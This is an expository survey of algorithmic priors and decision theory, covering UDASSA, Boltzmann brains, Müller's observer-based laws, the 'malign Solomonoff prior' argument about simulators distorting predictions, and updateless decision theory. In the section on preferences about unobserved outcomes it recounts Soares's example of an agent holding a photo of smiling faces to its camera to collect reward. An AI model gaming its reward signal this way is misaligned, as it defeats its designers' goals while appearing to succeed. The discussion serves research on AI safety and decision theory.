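Counting alone fails when a world contains infinitely many people with the same evidence. No probability distribution can give them all equal probability, for the reason Schmidhuber gave against equal weights for all of Tegmark's structures. Multiplying each world's probability by its number of suitable observers also makes any world with infinitely many of them infinitely more probable than any world with finitely many.

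In UDASSA, the readouts for a given world form a prefix-free code, so their weights add up to at most one. The total weight of all the observer-moments in a world is therefore at most the weight of its world program.

Suppose copies of Anna occupy an endless row of rooms, and the readouts for room n have a total weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), leaving aside the parts that all the readouts share. The first million rooms have a combined weight of 1,000,000/1,000,001, and extending the row to infinity raises that total by only one part in a million. So Anna can compare the finite row with the infinite one and assign a definite probability to being in any particular room.

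The rule also gives little weight to observers who are hard to locate. Some cosmological theories predict that long after the stars have burned out, random movements of particles will occasionally assemble a short-lived brain with exactly your present memories and sensations, called a Boltzmann brain. If that era never ends, there will be infinitely many Boltzmann brains and only one of you, so a simple count would make it almost certain that you are one of them.

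The wait for such a brain is roughly exponential in the number of atoms in it, so writing down the date it appears takes about as many bits as it has atoms. A readout that finds the brain by date therefore gives it negligible weight. A shorter readout locates the ordinary person first and then searches for the next exact match among the random particles. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the first match has about a millionth of the ordinary person's weight. Even if the instruction allows for later matches, all of them together have no more than that millionth. You would still be very likely to be the ordinary person, though by a much smaller margin than the calculation from dates suggests.

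UDASSA can handle quantum randomness in a similar way. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe. Physicists calculate the probability of an outcome by squaring the size of a number called its amplitude, but where this rule comes from is not obvious if all the outcomes happen. Under UDASSA, the readout has to select a branch, so the method of selection is as much a part of the theory as the laws. A readout that selects branches in proportion to the squared sizes fits past experiments, while one that uses the sizes without squaring them fits very badly. An observer should therefore expect the squaring rule to continue for the same reason they expect other laws to. This doesn't explain why the rule involves squares.

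### Should simple places be more likely?

The unequal weights that make infinite worlds manageable also apply to identical people. In the endless row, room 1 has a weight of 1/2 and room 2 a weight of 1/6. If the researchers use only those two rooms, both women should be 75 per cent confident that they are in room 1. Each would accept a bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $2 in room 2, since it is worth 25 cents to her on average. But exactly one woman is in each room, so together they are certain to lose $1. It is hard to see why a short room number should make someone more likely to be in that room.

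Landmarks have similarly odd effects. A civilisation that built the largest monument in the galaxy could shorten the readouts of everyone nearby and so increase the weight of their experiences. The bits of the world program also form a number, which a short readout could use as an address, increasing the weight of whoever happens to be there.

One could try to make the readouts nearly equal in length, at least in worlds with a finite population, but the number of copies would then matter more. If every readout has the same length, a world with a trillion copies of Anna gets a trillion times the weight of an equally simple world with one, before anyone has looked for the other copies. Giving later copies longer readouts reduces this factor, but only by treating those copies as less likely.

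Matolcsi has a related complaint, that the Solomonoff prior favours simple positions as well as simple laws. His version of the prior gives all descriptions of n bits a combined probability of about 1/n², so all descriptions longer than N bits share a probability of only about 1/N. Hutter's 111 bits for finding a person on Earth are too few to be much of a problem. But a description that also has to record the outcome of every random event in a branching universe could be enormously long, and people seem to live in branches with no simple description.

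In replies to readers, Matolcsi outlines a remedy. He distinguishes the hypothesis that a simple program produced his observations from the hypothesis that they are a random sample from a distribution with a simple description. Under the second hypothesis, an observer's position can be complicated even though the rule for choosing positions is simple.

Suppose there is one observer for each of about 2⁷⁵ stars, roughly Hutter's total. Suppose also that an instruction to choose a star at random takes 40 bits. Specifying a particular star takes 75 more bits, so each star gets a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁵, and all the stars together get 2⁻⁴⁰. If a conspicuous star has a separate 50-bit description, its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰. It outweighs any one ordinary star by a factor of 2⁶⁵, but the ordinary stars together outweigh it by about 1,000 to 1, so an observer should expect to live near an ordinary star.

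This remedy requires no new prior, because M is already a mixture of probabilistic laws. One of Matolcsi's readers makes the same point by noting that strings with no short description together have a fixed positive share of the probability, though each has very little. The remedy removes the worry that the prior predicts a simple position, but an observer near the conspicuous star still has 2⁶⁵ times the weight of an observer near any particular ordinary star.

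### From one moment to the next

An observer usually wants to know what will happen next, but UDASSA gives weights only to separate moments. Suppose a machine copies Anna at noon and copies the copy at one o'clock. At two o'clock, three women remember being Anna. If their readouts are equally long, each has a weight of 1/3.

On the previous day, Anna wonders how likely she is to be the original at two o'clock. Counting the women at two o'clock suggests 1/3. Following events in order suggests 1/2, because she has an even chance of remaining the original at noon and nobody copies the original after that. UDASSA favours neither answer, because it doesn't link Anna's present moment to any of the later ones. A strict follower of UDASSA would say there is no fact about which woman she will become. The weights may still help her choose between actions that affect all three, but they don't predict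 what she will experience.

Finney asks when someone "is" a given information object and whether they stay the same one, but he leaves both questions open. His only advice about the future is to expect a high-weight alternative over a low-weight one.

The sensory prior does better here because an observation string grows, so a readout that prints the whole string must follow one person through time. If the readout needs one extra bit each time that person is copied, following the original takes one bit and following either of the other two women takes two. Their relative weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which matches the result of following events in order. However, the answer now depends on how a machine encodes the choice between two copies.

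### Starting from the observer

Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2019) treats the step from one moment to the next as fundamental and does not start by assuming an external world. An observer is always in some observer state, a finite string that encodes everything in their memory, conscious or not, and what they are currently observing. Müller's main postulate is that an observer in state x moves to state x0 or x1. The chance of each is its conditional probability under Solomonoff's version of M, which is rescaled so that the two chances add up to one.

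These chances aren't degrees of belief. In Müller's example, an insect crawling towards the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even though it is too simple to hold beliefs about falling. The chances depend only on the observer's state, so what we call the world has to emerge from such states.

He first proves that regularities tend to persist. Take any property of the observer's state that a program can check and that the state can always keep as it grows, such as having at least 90 per cent ones once it is ten bits long. The proof goes as follows:

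1. Some program prints an endless string that has the property at every stage. The program builds it bit by bit, each time choosing a bit that preserves the property.
2. M gives every beginning of that string at least some fixed probability c.
3. The probability that the property has held at every stage so far therefore never falls below c, however long the observer's history becomes.
4. That probability is a product of the chances of keeping the property at each step, given that it has held until then. The product can stay above c only if the chances of losing the property add up to no more than ln(1/c).

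If a 20-bit program prints a suitable string, the chances of losing the property at each step add up to at most 14 over an endless history, so they must tend towards zero. The result also covers contrived properties, such as one requiring every bit to be 1 until some distant date and 0 afterwards. Müller replies that simple properties become stable much sooner, because the strings that have them need shorter programs, which makes c larger.

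His main theorem applies to any law μ whose probabilities a program can calculate. If K(μ) is the length of μ's shortest description, then with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances that govern the observer's next state converge to those given by μ. The proof uses two facts from the earlier error bound. M's predictions converge to μ's on a set of histories that has probability one under μ, and M gives any set of histories at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the set's probability under μ.

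Suppose the observer's chances converge to such a law. A short program can then make a universal machine generate states with those chances, using random bits where the law leaves the outcome open. Müller suggests that an observer would regard this computation as an external world. They could use its present condition to predict their own experiences and could trace its earlier conditions. The computation starts from a short program, so its early stages are simple, and Müller compares its start to the Big Bang. A "locator function" reads the observer's state from the computation, as Hutter's readout does. Müller's theory differs from Hutter's in treating the world as a model that successfully predicts the observations rather than as what produces them.

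The theorem guarantees only a minimum probability for each law, and for a law with a 100-bit description that minimum is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Müller doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable law with probability one, but he assumes in the rest of the paper that they do. The process doesn't have to contain space, matter or other people, since any short program that gives the right chances is enough.

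### Other people, copies and forgetting

Müller addresses the existence of other people separately. Suppose Alice has found an external world of this kind, and it contains someone she calls Bob. The law of that world gives probabilities for what will happen in Bob's brain. But Bob also has an observer state, and by the main postulate his experiences follow M. Nothing so far ensures that these two sets of probabilities agree. Alice's world might make it nearly certain that Bob will see the sun rise tomorrow, while Bob himself is likely to experience something else.

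Müller proves that this disagreement disappears in the long run if a program can read Bob's state from Alice's world, and if the state never loses a bit and always eventually gains another. Then, with probability one according to Alice's world, the two sets of probabilities get arbitrarily close as Bob's state grows, again because M's predictions converge to those of any computable law. Müller calls this the emergence of objective reality. The theorem doesn't guarantee such agreement when Bob's state is short, and Müller uses the term "probabilistic zombie" for the case in which the probabilities differ greatly.

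Real people forget, which conflicts with the second assumption and with the main postulate, in which each new state contains the whole of the previous one. Müller calls his postulates deficient for this reason and treats them as an approximation for observers who remember most of their past. He would prefer a rule that allowed a state to lose information, but doesn't know how to define one. The theory therefore doesn't cover the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, because the drug makes her forget.

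Anna's copies raise a different difficulty. In Müller's theory, an observer state is a string, so two women in the same state count as one observer state. A copy can affect the chances only by giving programs another way to produce the string. For a given universal machine, the theory gives a chance that Anna's next experience will be the original's. But another machine can give a very different chance, and Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. So his theory includes the link that UDASSA lacks, but it doesn't decide between 1/2 and 1/3.

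More recently, Müller argued in *Algorithmic idealism*, a set of slides that cites his 2026 paper with Caroline Jones, that theories that begin with the world can't always yield a prediction for one observer either. Physicists normally predict an observation by finding the observer in the world, calculating how the world will evolve and picking out the part that the observer will see. Müller's "Restriction A" is the claim that, for some experiments, physical theories can't provide joint probabilities for what all the agents will observe. When there are several agents, each may still have good predictions that don't fit together into one set of facts, while a lone agent may have no prediction at all.

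In one thought experiment he presents, a woman called Freya enters a closed laboratory, where a machine duplicates her. An experimenter outside asks which side of the room she is on, and the copy that answers more slowly is destroyed. The experimenter, who may not know about the duplication, assumes that there was a single fact about what Freya saw and that it had some probability. But each copy made its own observation, so "the probability that Freya saw the left side" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which later person counts as Freya.

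In another, one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. They then go back to sleep, lose their memories of the rooms and merge into one woman. She is continuous with the Freya who arrived at the laboratory, but she can't identify herself with only one of the two who woke. The 2019 postulates can't describe her either, because her final state has lost information that both copies had.

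## Can the inhabitants of a simulated world distort the predictions?

The sensory prior adds up the weights of all the programs that print an observer's data. Some of these programs simulate another world, and their output depends on its inhabitants' choices. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argued that such inhabitants could control the predictions. Mark Xu (2020) developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A prior is malign in this sense if agents with their own aims control much of the weight behind its predictions.

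Xu illustrates the idea with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python's exec command runs any text in quotation marks as ordinary code. The shortest way to write nearly any program in the new language is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by a normal Python program in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest program for someone's observations might produce them indirectly, by simulating another world.

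### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose someone records a camera's signal as a string x and uses M to predict what comes next before making an important decision. The argument has four premises:

1. Some short world programs produce intelligent life.
2. The inhabitants can work out which observation strings matter to people who use M.
3. They can put copies of those strings where a short readout program will find them.
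4. Once their copy has matched x, they can choose the bits that follow.

Xu bases his estimate for the first premise on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. He allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square, and 2 for instructions to read a certain cell at regular intervals. That makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Small patterns can grow forever, but Xu has no example of one that leads to intelligent life, and finding one would strongly support the premise.

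The second premise relies on the fact that M doesn't penalise programs for running a long time. The inhabitants could spend billions of years simulating other worlds and looking for people who base important decisions on M.

The inhabitants can't see which readout, if any, applies to their world, but they can guess that simple ones have the most weight. In the Game of Life, they might take control of cells near the starting pattern. They can also use many places at once. One objection is that the simplest readouts start at the beginning of time, long before anyone is alive to control them. Xu replies that a readout for a camera on Earth also has to start late, so both kinds of program need extra bits to specify a late start.

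The fourth premise doesn't require a program that gives correct predictions and then false ones to be longer than one that gives only correct predictions. The program specifies only a world and a readout, and the inhabitants themselves come up with the plan to deceive.

### The bit count

The inhabitants, or simulators, control the prediction if their world program and readout together take fewer bits than the true world program and the information needed to locate the string in it. Their total must include the bits needed to pick out the right string, because they have many strings to copy. If they divide their effort equally among a million strings, each string gets a millionth of their weight, which adds about 20 bits to the total.

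Suppose they choose worlds to copy using the same prior, so that a world with a 1,000-bit program gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of their effort. Within each world, they copy only the data of people making important decisions. The figures below are invented.

| | True world | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| World program | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| Readout program | 300 bits | 30 bits |
| Chance that the inhabitants try this | 0 bits | 20 bits |
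| Choosing the true world to copy | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Choosing the observer in that world | 0 bits | 50 bits |
| Total | 1,300 bits | 1,200 bits |

The simulators have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true world, so they control the prediction. The 1,000 bits for the true world appear in both columns and cancel out. The simulators need only 50 bits to locate the observer, while the ordinary readout needs 300. That 250-bit difference is larger than the 150 bits needed for their own world, its readout and the chance that they try to influence the prediction. If the ordinary readout took only 150 bits, the true world would have 2⁵⁰ times the simulators' weight.

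*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) makes a similar comparison between the length of the simulators' laws and the number of bits needed to point to one predictor in our world. An ordinary readout has to distinguish that predictor from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, whereas simulators would consider only places where someone makes decisions. Hutter's address for one person on Earth took 111 bits, not counting the instructions for recognising a person. Xu's estimate for the simulators' world and readout was 128 bits. These figures are too rough and too close to show whether the simulators have the advantage. Settling that would require the shortest readout for a real sensor, which nobody knows how to find.

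Xu is more confident because he compares his 10 to 1,000 bytes with the information needed to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of M. He guesses that this takes at least a megabyte, which would leave the simulators a wide margin. But the simulators also have to pick out that decision, so much of the megabyte counts on both sides of the comparison.

He adds that the length of the simulators' world program depends on the universal machine, so they can ignore everyone whose machine makes it long. If only one world in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable machine, this saves them another 20 to 30 bits.

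Wei Dai suggests a case in which the simulators live under the same laws as the observer but with different starting conditions, and build a trillion replicas of the observer's planet. The laws then take the same number of bits to describe for a replica as for the original, so each replica has about as much weight as the original if it is about as easy to find. The trillion replicas together need not have a trillion times the weight of one, though, because picking out one of them could take another 40 bits. As with Anna's copies, the answer depends on which readouts are short.

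### Why a bare prior over worlds is not affected

The simulators cannot change the weight of their own world under the world prior. If their world program has 100 bits, it contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whether or not they copy other people's data. The prior also does not predict what any particular observer will sense, so the simulators have no such predictions to distort.

Someone could instead use M to predict the rest of a world's history from a complete record of it so far. Simulators could copy that record too, but the true world program prints it without a readout. With the figures in the table, the true world would need 1,000 bits and the simulators 1,150. The simulators lose their advantage because it came from finding an observer in fewer bits, and predicting from a complete record doesn't require finding one.

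The problem returns when an observer uses the prior over worlds to predict their own data, because this requires a rule for weighting locations. Simulators can exploit a rule that favours places they can control. UDASSA, which weights locations by the length of their readouts, is such a rule.

### Can the simulators aim?

In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen objects that the inhabitants can't know how to affect the output. A machine writes to its output tape but never reads from it, so the tape can't affect the simulated world or give its inhabitants any information. For every machine that prints a 1 in certain circumstances, an equally probable machine prints a 0 in those circumstances. Cohen gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. Inhabitants who understood their physics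 perfectly would still face 3⁸⁰ possible combinations of these instructions.

He also thinks a conspicuous place would be a poor guess, because if the output came from a simple part of the simulators' world, a much simpler machine could probably print the same thing. And if the simulators believe their world keeps running only while its output matches someone's data, they would expect a false prediction to end it.

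Christiano answers that the simulators don't need to know which readout is in use. Their world occurs in many programs with different readouts, and they only need to make some of these print x followed by the bit they want. Their influence on the prediction depends on whether those programs have more weight than the ones that read the actual camera. For illustration, he supposes that 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all readouts copy a particular camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ copy the most energetic events in the universe. A civilisation that controlled those events would have an advantage of a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰. Uncertainty about whether a readout swaps 0 and 1 halves both fractions, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

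A wrong guess also wouldn't produce the opposite prediction. Suppose the simulators use one frequency of light for a 1 and another for a 0, but the readout swaps them. The output then doesn't match x, so the calculation excludes the program. Christiano also rejects the suicide argument, because he imagines people reasoning about the simulators' world, not running it.

This seems a good answer to the claim that ignorance makes influence impossible. It leaves open how large the fractions really are, and Cohen later gave rough estimates for each step:

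| What has to happen | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 bits |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 bits |
| The inhabitants guess a readout correctly | 40 bits |
| They decide to copy strings that matter to users of M | 15 bits |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 bits |
| Total | 96 bits |

Cohen compares this total with the length of a program that needs no simulators. The program searches possible worlds for strings on which important decisions depend and prints them without distortion. He estimates its length at 30 bits, which would give it 2⁶⁶ times the simulators' weight. But his estimates range from 18 to 150 bits for guessing the readout and from 18 to 100 bits for the direct search, so the simulators could instead have more weight.

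Christiano replies that a program could also search for signals that a civilisation built to be found. This would replace the first three steps, and he thinks such signals are very probably easier to describe than important decisions. Cohen agrees that the search would save a lot of bits, but his first guess is that the two searches differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits. If the last two steps still take 20 bits, the search for signals would have to be more than 20 bits shorter than the search for decisions. Christiano finds 20 bits surprisingly high, since it means only one civilisation in a million would try, and he thinks the search for signals could need far fewer. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to write both programs for the same machine and compare their lengths.

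### Would they bother?

Christiano mainly doubts whether any civilisation would want to distort the predictions. Since nobody can run every program, someone using M would have to reason about what simulators would probably do. The simulators would have a motive only if that person's conclusions depended closely enough on what the simulators actually chose. Decision theorists disagree about whether this sort of dependence gives the simulators a reason to act, and more facts about program lengths wouldn't settle the question.

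A civilisation might distort the predictions even if it is unlikely to try. A 1 per cent chance of trying adds only about 7 bits to its total description length. Christiano gives the example of simulators with 1,000 times the weight of the true explanation, which is 99.9 per cent of the combined weight. If their chance of acting halves, their share falls only to 99.8 per cent.

The attempt would also use computing power that the simulators might want for something else. Xu replies that the amount needed is largely fixed, while they could influence many worlds.

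Civilisations with opposing aims might cancel out one another's influence, but Xu thinks the one with the shortest program could easily have most of the weight, because weight falls exponentially with program length. If a hundred were equally matched, they could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise leave it to the others. However, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that computable worlds have no access to M, so inhabitants of different worlds may find it hard to reason about one another.

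*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a similar objection to the second premise. Since no program can compute M, beings inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does, so it isn't clear how they could search for worlds where people use it. They could look for people who use an approximation instead, but one that excludes slow programs might also exclude the simulators, who need time to evolve and study other worlds.

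### A limit on total error but not on timing

The simulators can't deceive the same observer forever. If the true world program and readout total 1,300 bits, then under the error bound the simulators can make the false bit more likely than the true one at most 1,300 times. Each false prediction also removes the programs that made it.

The simulators may need to mislead the observer only once, though, and the bound doesn't restrict when that happens. They could predict correctly for years before lying about an irreversible decision. Christiano accepts that later observations would refute their programs, but only after the critical prediction. The bound also covers only predictions that the observer can check. If M wrongly predicts that an action would lead to disaster and the observer avoids it, no later bit reveals the mistake.

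Experience might partly protect an observer's predictions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues that the moments most worth interfering with have short descriptions. There are few short descriptions, so these moments become rarer over time. An observer who passes many of them without interference should eventually stop expecting it, though this could take many years. Dai adds that simulators could abandon a simulation after interfering and start a new one from a later point in the observer's history, so the total weight of the simulations need not fall.

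### Ordinary reasoning about simulations

Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the Solomonoff prior isn't essential to the problem. He imagines humans deciding whether to fight an alien neighbour or give in to its demands for territory. They ask an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice their president will approve of in ten years. The answer by ordinary reasoning is war, which the humans would probably win.

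The oracle then reasons that a civilisation with few resources to spare could still simulate an oracle at a moment like this, perhaps millions of times for each real case. It concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common than human ones among civilisations able to run such simulations. Simulators with the aliens' values would show the oracle a satisfied president if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. The oracle therefore predicts that giving in will satisfy the president, and the humans lose their territory.

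Matolcsi thinks the Solomonoff prior matters mainly in an infinite universe, where observers can't simply be counted, so something else has to determine how much weight each one gets. Simulators can then gain influence by running one simulation in an easily described place instead of running millions. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he says this problem affects every formal prior he can think of.

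His version still depends on guesses about who runs simulations and why. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* objects that someone in a simulation can't infer anything about the simulators' values, because every kind of simulator is possible. The reply is that simulators' values might still have something in common that pushes predictions in one direction.

Someone could also accept the oracle's conclusion and deny that anything has gone wrong, because if most observers with this evidence really are in simulations, a good prior should reflect that. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* starts from that view but identifies a possible mistake in M. We know that anything that makes predictions about our world is part of it, but this assumption isn't built into M, so M treats data from a robot's camera as no more likely than data from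 inside a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain why the data come from the camera, so M may give such simulators too much weight. A prior that took the predictor's existence for granted would remove that advantage, but Matolcsi's oracle could still reach the same answer by counting simulations.

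## Can an agent act on a prior over worlds without locating itself?

Anyone who predicts their own experience from a prior over worlds needs a rule for weighting locations, and simulators may be able to exploit that rule. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a way to choose actions without such a rule, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In UDT, each world is a program whose weight stays fixed whatever the agent observes. The agent picks the policy with the best weighted outcome across all the worlds that run its decision procedure.

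### One decision in many worlds

Dai describes the agent as a program S. Its input X contains all its memories and sensory data, and its output Y is its decision. A world program that simulates the agent's brain or circuits contains S and at some point runs S on X. S returns the same Y in every world that runs it on X. The decision also determines what happens in worlds that run a differently written program, as long as that program always gives the same outputs as S. The agent doesn't have to work out which of these worlds it is in, or which copy it is, because its choice applies to all of them.

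A policy gives an output for every possible input. Let wᵢ be the weight of world program i, and let Uᵢ(π) be the value of that world's history if the agent follows policy π. The agent chooses the policy with the highest total

V(π) = Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(π), summed over all world programs i.

The Solomonoff prior can supply the weights. Dai's own version is more general because it lets the value of one world's history depend on what happens in other worlds.

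This may sound like a recipe for ignoring evidence, but it usually leads to the same decisions as Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent has received X and is comparing two outputs:

1. In some worlds nothing depends on what S would do with X. They add the same amount to both totals, so the agent can ignore them.
2. In the other worlds, the agent compares the weighted values of the two outputs.
3. Dividing all the remaining weights by their sum doesn't change which output is better. If each remaining world runs S on X exactly once, the divided weights are the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give after observing X.

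Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy. Under the policy with the best average score over all possible orders, the agent starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after a red ball. It always states the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, though it never changes the weight of any order.

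### Counterfactual mugging

Updating and updateless agents disagree when what happens in a world depends on what the agent would do with an input it never receives there. Vladimir Nesov gives the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear about this after the coin has landed tails.

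| Your policy if asked | Tails world | Heads world | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that has conditioned on seeing tails assigns the heads world probability zero. It counts only the loss of $100, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent still assigns each world a weight of 1/2, so it pays.

The two standard decision theories recommend refusing. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if asked early enough, which for the causal theory means before Omega examined them to make its prediction. An agent asked that early has a reason to bind its future self, for example with a contract to forfeit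 $1,000 if it refuses. In Nesov's story the agent has no chance to do this, because nobody mentions the game until the coin has landed.

The equal weights in the table come from the fair coin. If a separate world program fixed each outcome, the programs' lengths would affect the weights. Paying is worthwhile only if the heads world has more than a hundredth of the weight of the tails world. Under the Solomonoff prior, the agent would pay if the heads program were up to six bits longer than the tails program, since 2⁻⁶ is 1/64, but refuse if it were seven bits longer. Here, unlike in prediction, even a lifetime of evidence does not reduce the influence of the starting weights.

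One of Nesov's readers exploits this by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33 per cent. Another reader answers that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has actually appeared. But an updateless agent can't use that answer, because it still uses the weights it had before anyone appeared. It has to judge how much weight the prior gives each kind of being, and nobody knows how to work that out for the Solomonoff prior.

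An agent that does update might still pay if it thinks it could be part of Omega's prediction, as noted on LessWrong. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating you as you see the coin land tails. Each world then contains one person who sees tails, and if both are equally easy to locate, you should give each world a probability of 1/2. Paying is again worth $4,950, provided you care about money that goes to the real you. This argument requires a rule for weighting the simulated person against the real one, and it fails if Omega can predict your choice without simulating anyone. An updateless agent pays whether or not Omega runs a simulation, because the prediction depends on what S would do in both cases.

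A critic can reply that the heads world didn't happen, so a person who cares only about what can still happen should keep the $100. Defenders of UDT have a symmetrical version of the story in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay end up $9,900 richer either way, while people who refuse get nothing. So ignoring the outcome that didn't happen can leave you worse off by anyone's standards. But the critic may still be right about Nesov's original case, where paying helps only in a world that the critic doesn't care about.

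### Why the agent has to choose a whole policy

The first version of Dai's updateless decision theory, now called UDT1, chooses an output only for the current input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally defines this version and a later one, UDT1.1, which chooses the entire table of inputs and outputs at once.

The difference matters in a case described on LessWrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent sees heads and is 90 per cent confident that it would choose $10 on tails. In the heads world, choosing $10 is then worth $9 on average and choosing $20 is worth $2, so it chooses $10. If it reasons the same way on tails, it chooses $10 there too, which confirms its belief but earns it $10 less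 than it could have had. A UDT1.1 agent compares all four policies and chooses $20 on both sides, which earns $20. Choosing $10 on both sides earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing.

### Copies

Anna and her copy each accepted a bet that wins $1 in room 1 and loses $2 in room 2, so together they were certain to lose. If both are updateless, they run the same procedure on the same input, so they both accept or both refuse. If they value their combined money, they refuse.

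They do need to know how to value the two outcomes together. An agent that cared three times as much about the woman in room 1 would accept the bet, as UDASSA recommends. The question of how to weight locations therefore becomes a question of how much each copy matters, and the answer has to come from the agent's preferences.

Matolcsi reaches a similar position in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He looks for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event in question, and suggests a happy new planet that appears far away. That works for ordinary questions such as the chance of high inflation, and he thinks it gives 1/3 for heads in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. But if the question is whether you are in a simulation, he can't say whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. For questions like these, he declines to give a probability and instead asks which decision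 someone has to make.

### Preferences about what nobody observes

AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, so it can value only what it senses. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the example of designers who want an agent to make people happy and reward it whenever its video feed shows smiling human faces. A sufficiently capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Soares concludes that, for most goals, judging how well an agent has done requires looking at what happens in the world, not just at what the agent observes.

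An agent with goals of this kind needs probabilities or weights for complete worlds. Suppose the observer who can't tell world A from world B has a button. Pressing it takes one unit of value from the observer and gives ten to people in a second galaxy, which exists only in A. Under the world prior, A is almost certain, so pressing gains about nine units on average. If the weights include the readouts, A has a probability of only 1/33, so pressing loses about 0.7 units on average. The sensory prior doesn't determine an expected value for pressing the button.

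UDT uses the world prior's weights, since it doesn't penalise a world for making the agent hard to find. It also avoids the worst consequence of omitting the readout. The All-a-Carte world, which lists all the whole numbers, has far more weight than our universe, but it can't affect the agent's choice. A program that counts in binary never runs the agent's decision procedure, so its history is the same under every policy.

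The Great Programmer's multiverse is harder to dismiss because it does run the agent, and its short program gives it more weight than any ordinary world. The agent's preferences must then specify how much each world inside the multiverse matters. If they discount each world by the length of its program, A still outweighs B by a factor of about a million, and the agent still presses the button. If they value all the worlds equally, the total value may be infinite under every policy.

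An agent also has to translate its preferences about worlds into facts about programs. Dai calls this a major open problem, and Soares shows how hard it is with a simple goal, to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But a world program may contain nothing labelled as an atom, and if the world runs on quantum mechanics, the match between its contents and our idea of an atom will be complicated and have many borderline cases. Nobody has a method for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

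### Weights as degrees of concern

If observations never change the weights, it is less obvious that they are probabilities. Dai sets out four interpretations in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*:

1. Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
3. All possible worlds are real to some degree, and the weights measure how real each one is.
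4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai finds something arbitrary in all four interpretations. Before making any observations, we know nothing about what might make one world real or more real than another, so we have no basis for choosing the weights. He leans towards the fourth interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admits that it may just add another hard problem about values.

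The formula for V(π) fits this interpretation well, because each weight appears only as a multiplier of a value. Halving a world's weight and doubling the value of everything in it changes no decisions, so we can't tell from an updateless agent's choices whether it thinks a world is improbable or cares less about it.

A reader asked why, on this view, people shouldn't give all the weight to worlds where their wishes come true. Dai compared this to changing one's values so that everything has infinite value, which nobody has any reason to do. He then asked whether the reader, if shown a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real, would start putting all their money into lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cares more about simple worlds.

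The lottery question shows that most people act as though simple worlds have more weight, but they might do so because they believe the world is simple, not because they care more about simple worlds. Matolcsi worries about treating probabilities as merely subjective. If a friend says Bigfoot has a 50 per cent chance of being in the next room, the friend seems to be making a mistake, not expressing a taste like preferring vanilla to chocolate.

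Treating the weights as degrees of concern also changes what the Solomonoff prior means. If one world's program is ten bits longer than another's, the same suffering would matter about a thousandth as much in the world with the longer program. The arguments from counting programs were about which world we are likely to be in, and they give no reason to care less about people whose laws of physics take longer to write down.

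### Does the theory need the Solomonoff prior?

UDT doesn't require these particular weights, and some of its supporters don't regard the Solomonoff prior as part of the theory. The toy problems use two or three worlds with weights chosen by hand. Dai writes about programs only for simplicity and says the argument extends to worlds that no program computes. He suggests the default should be Tegmark's multiverse of all mathematical structures, with preferences that rank sentences of set theory.

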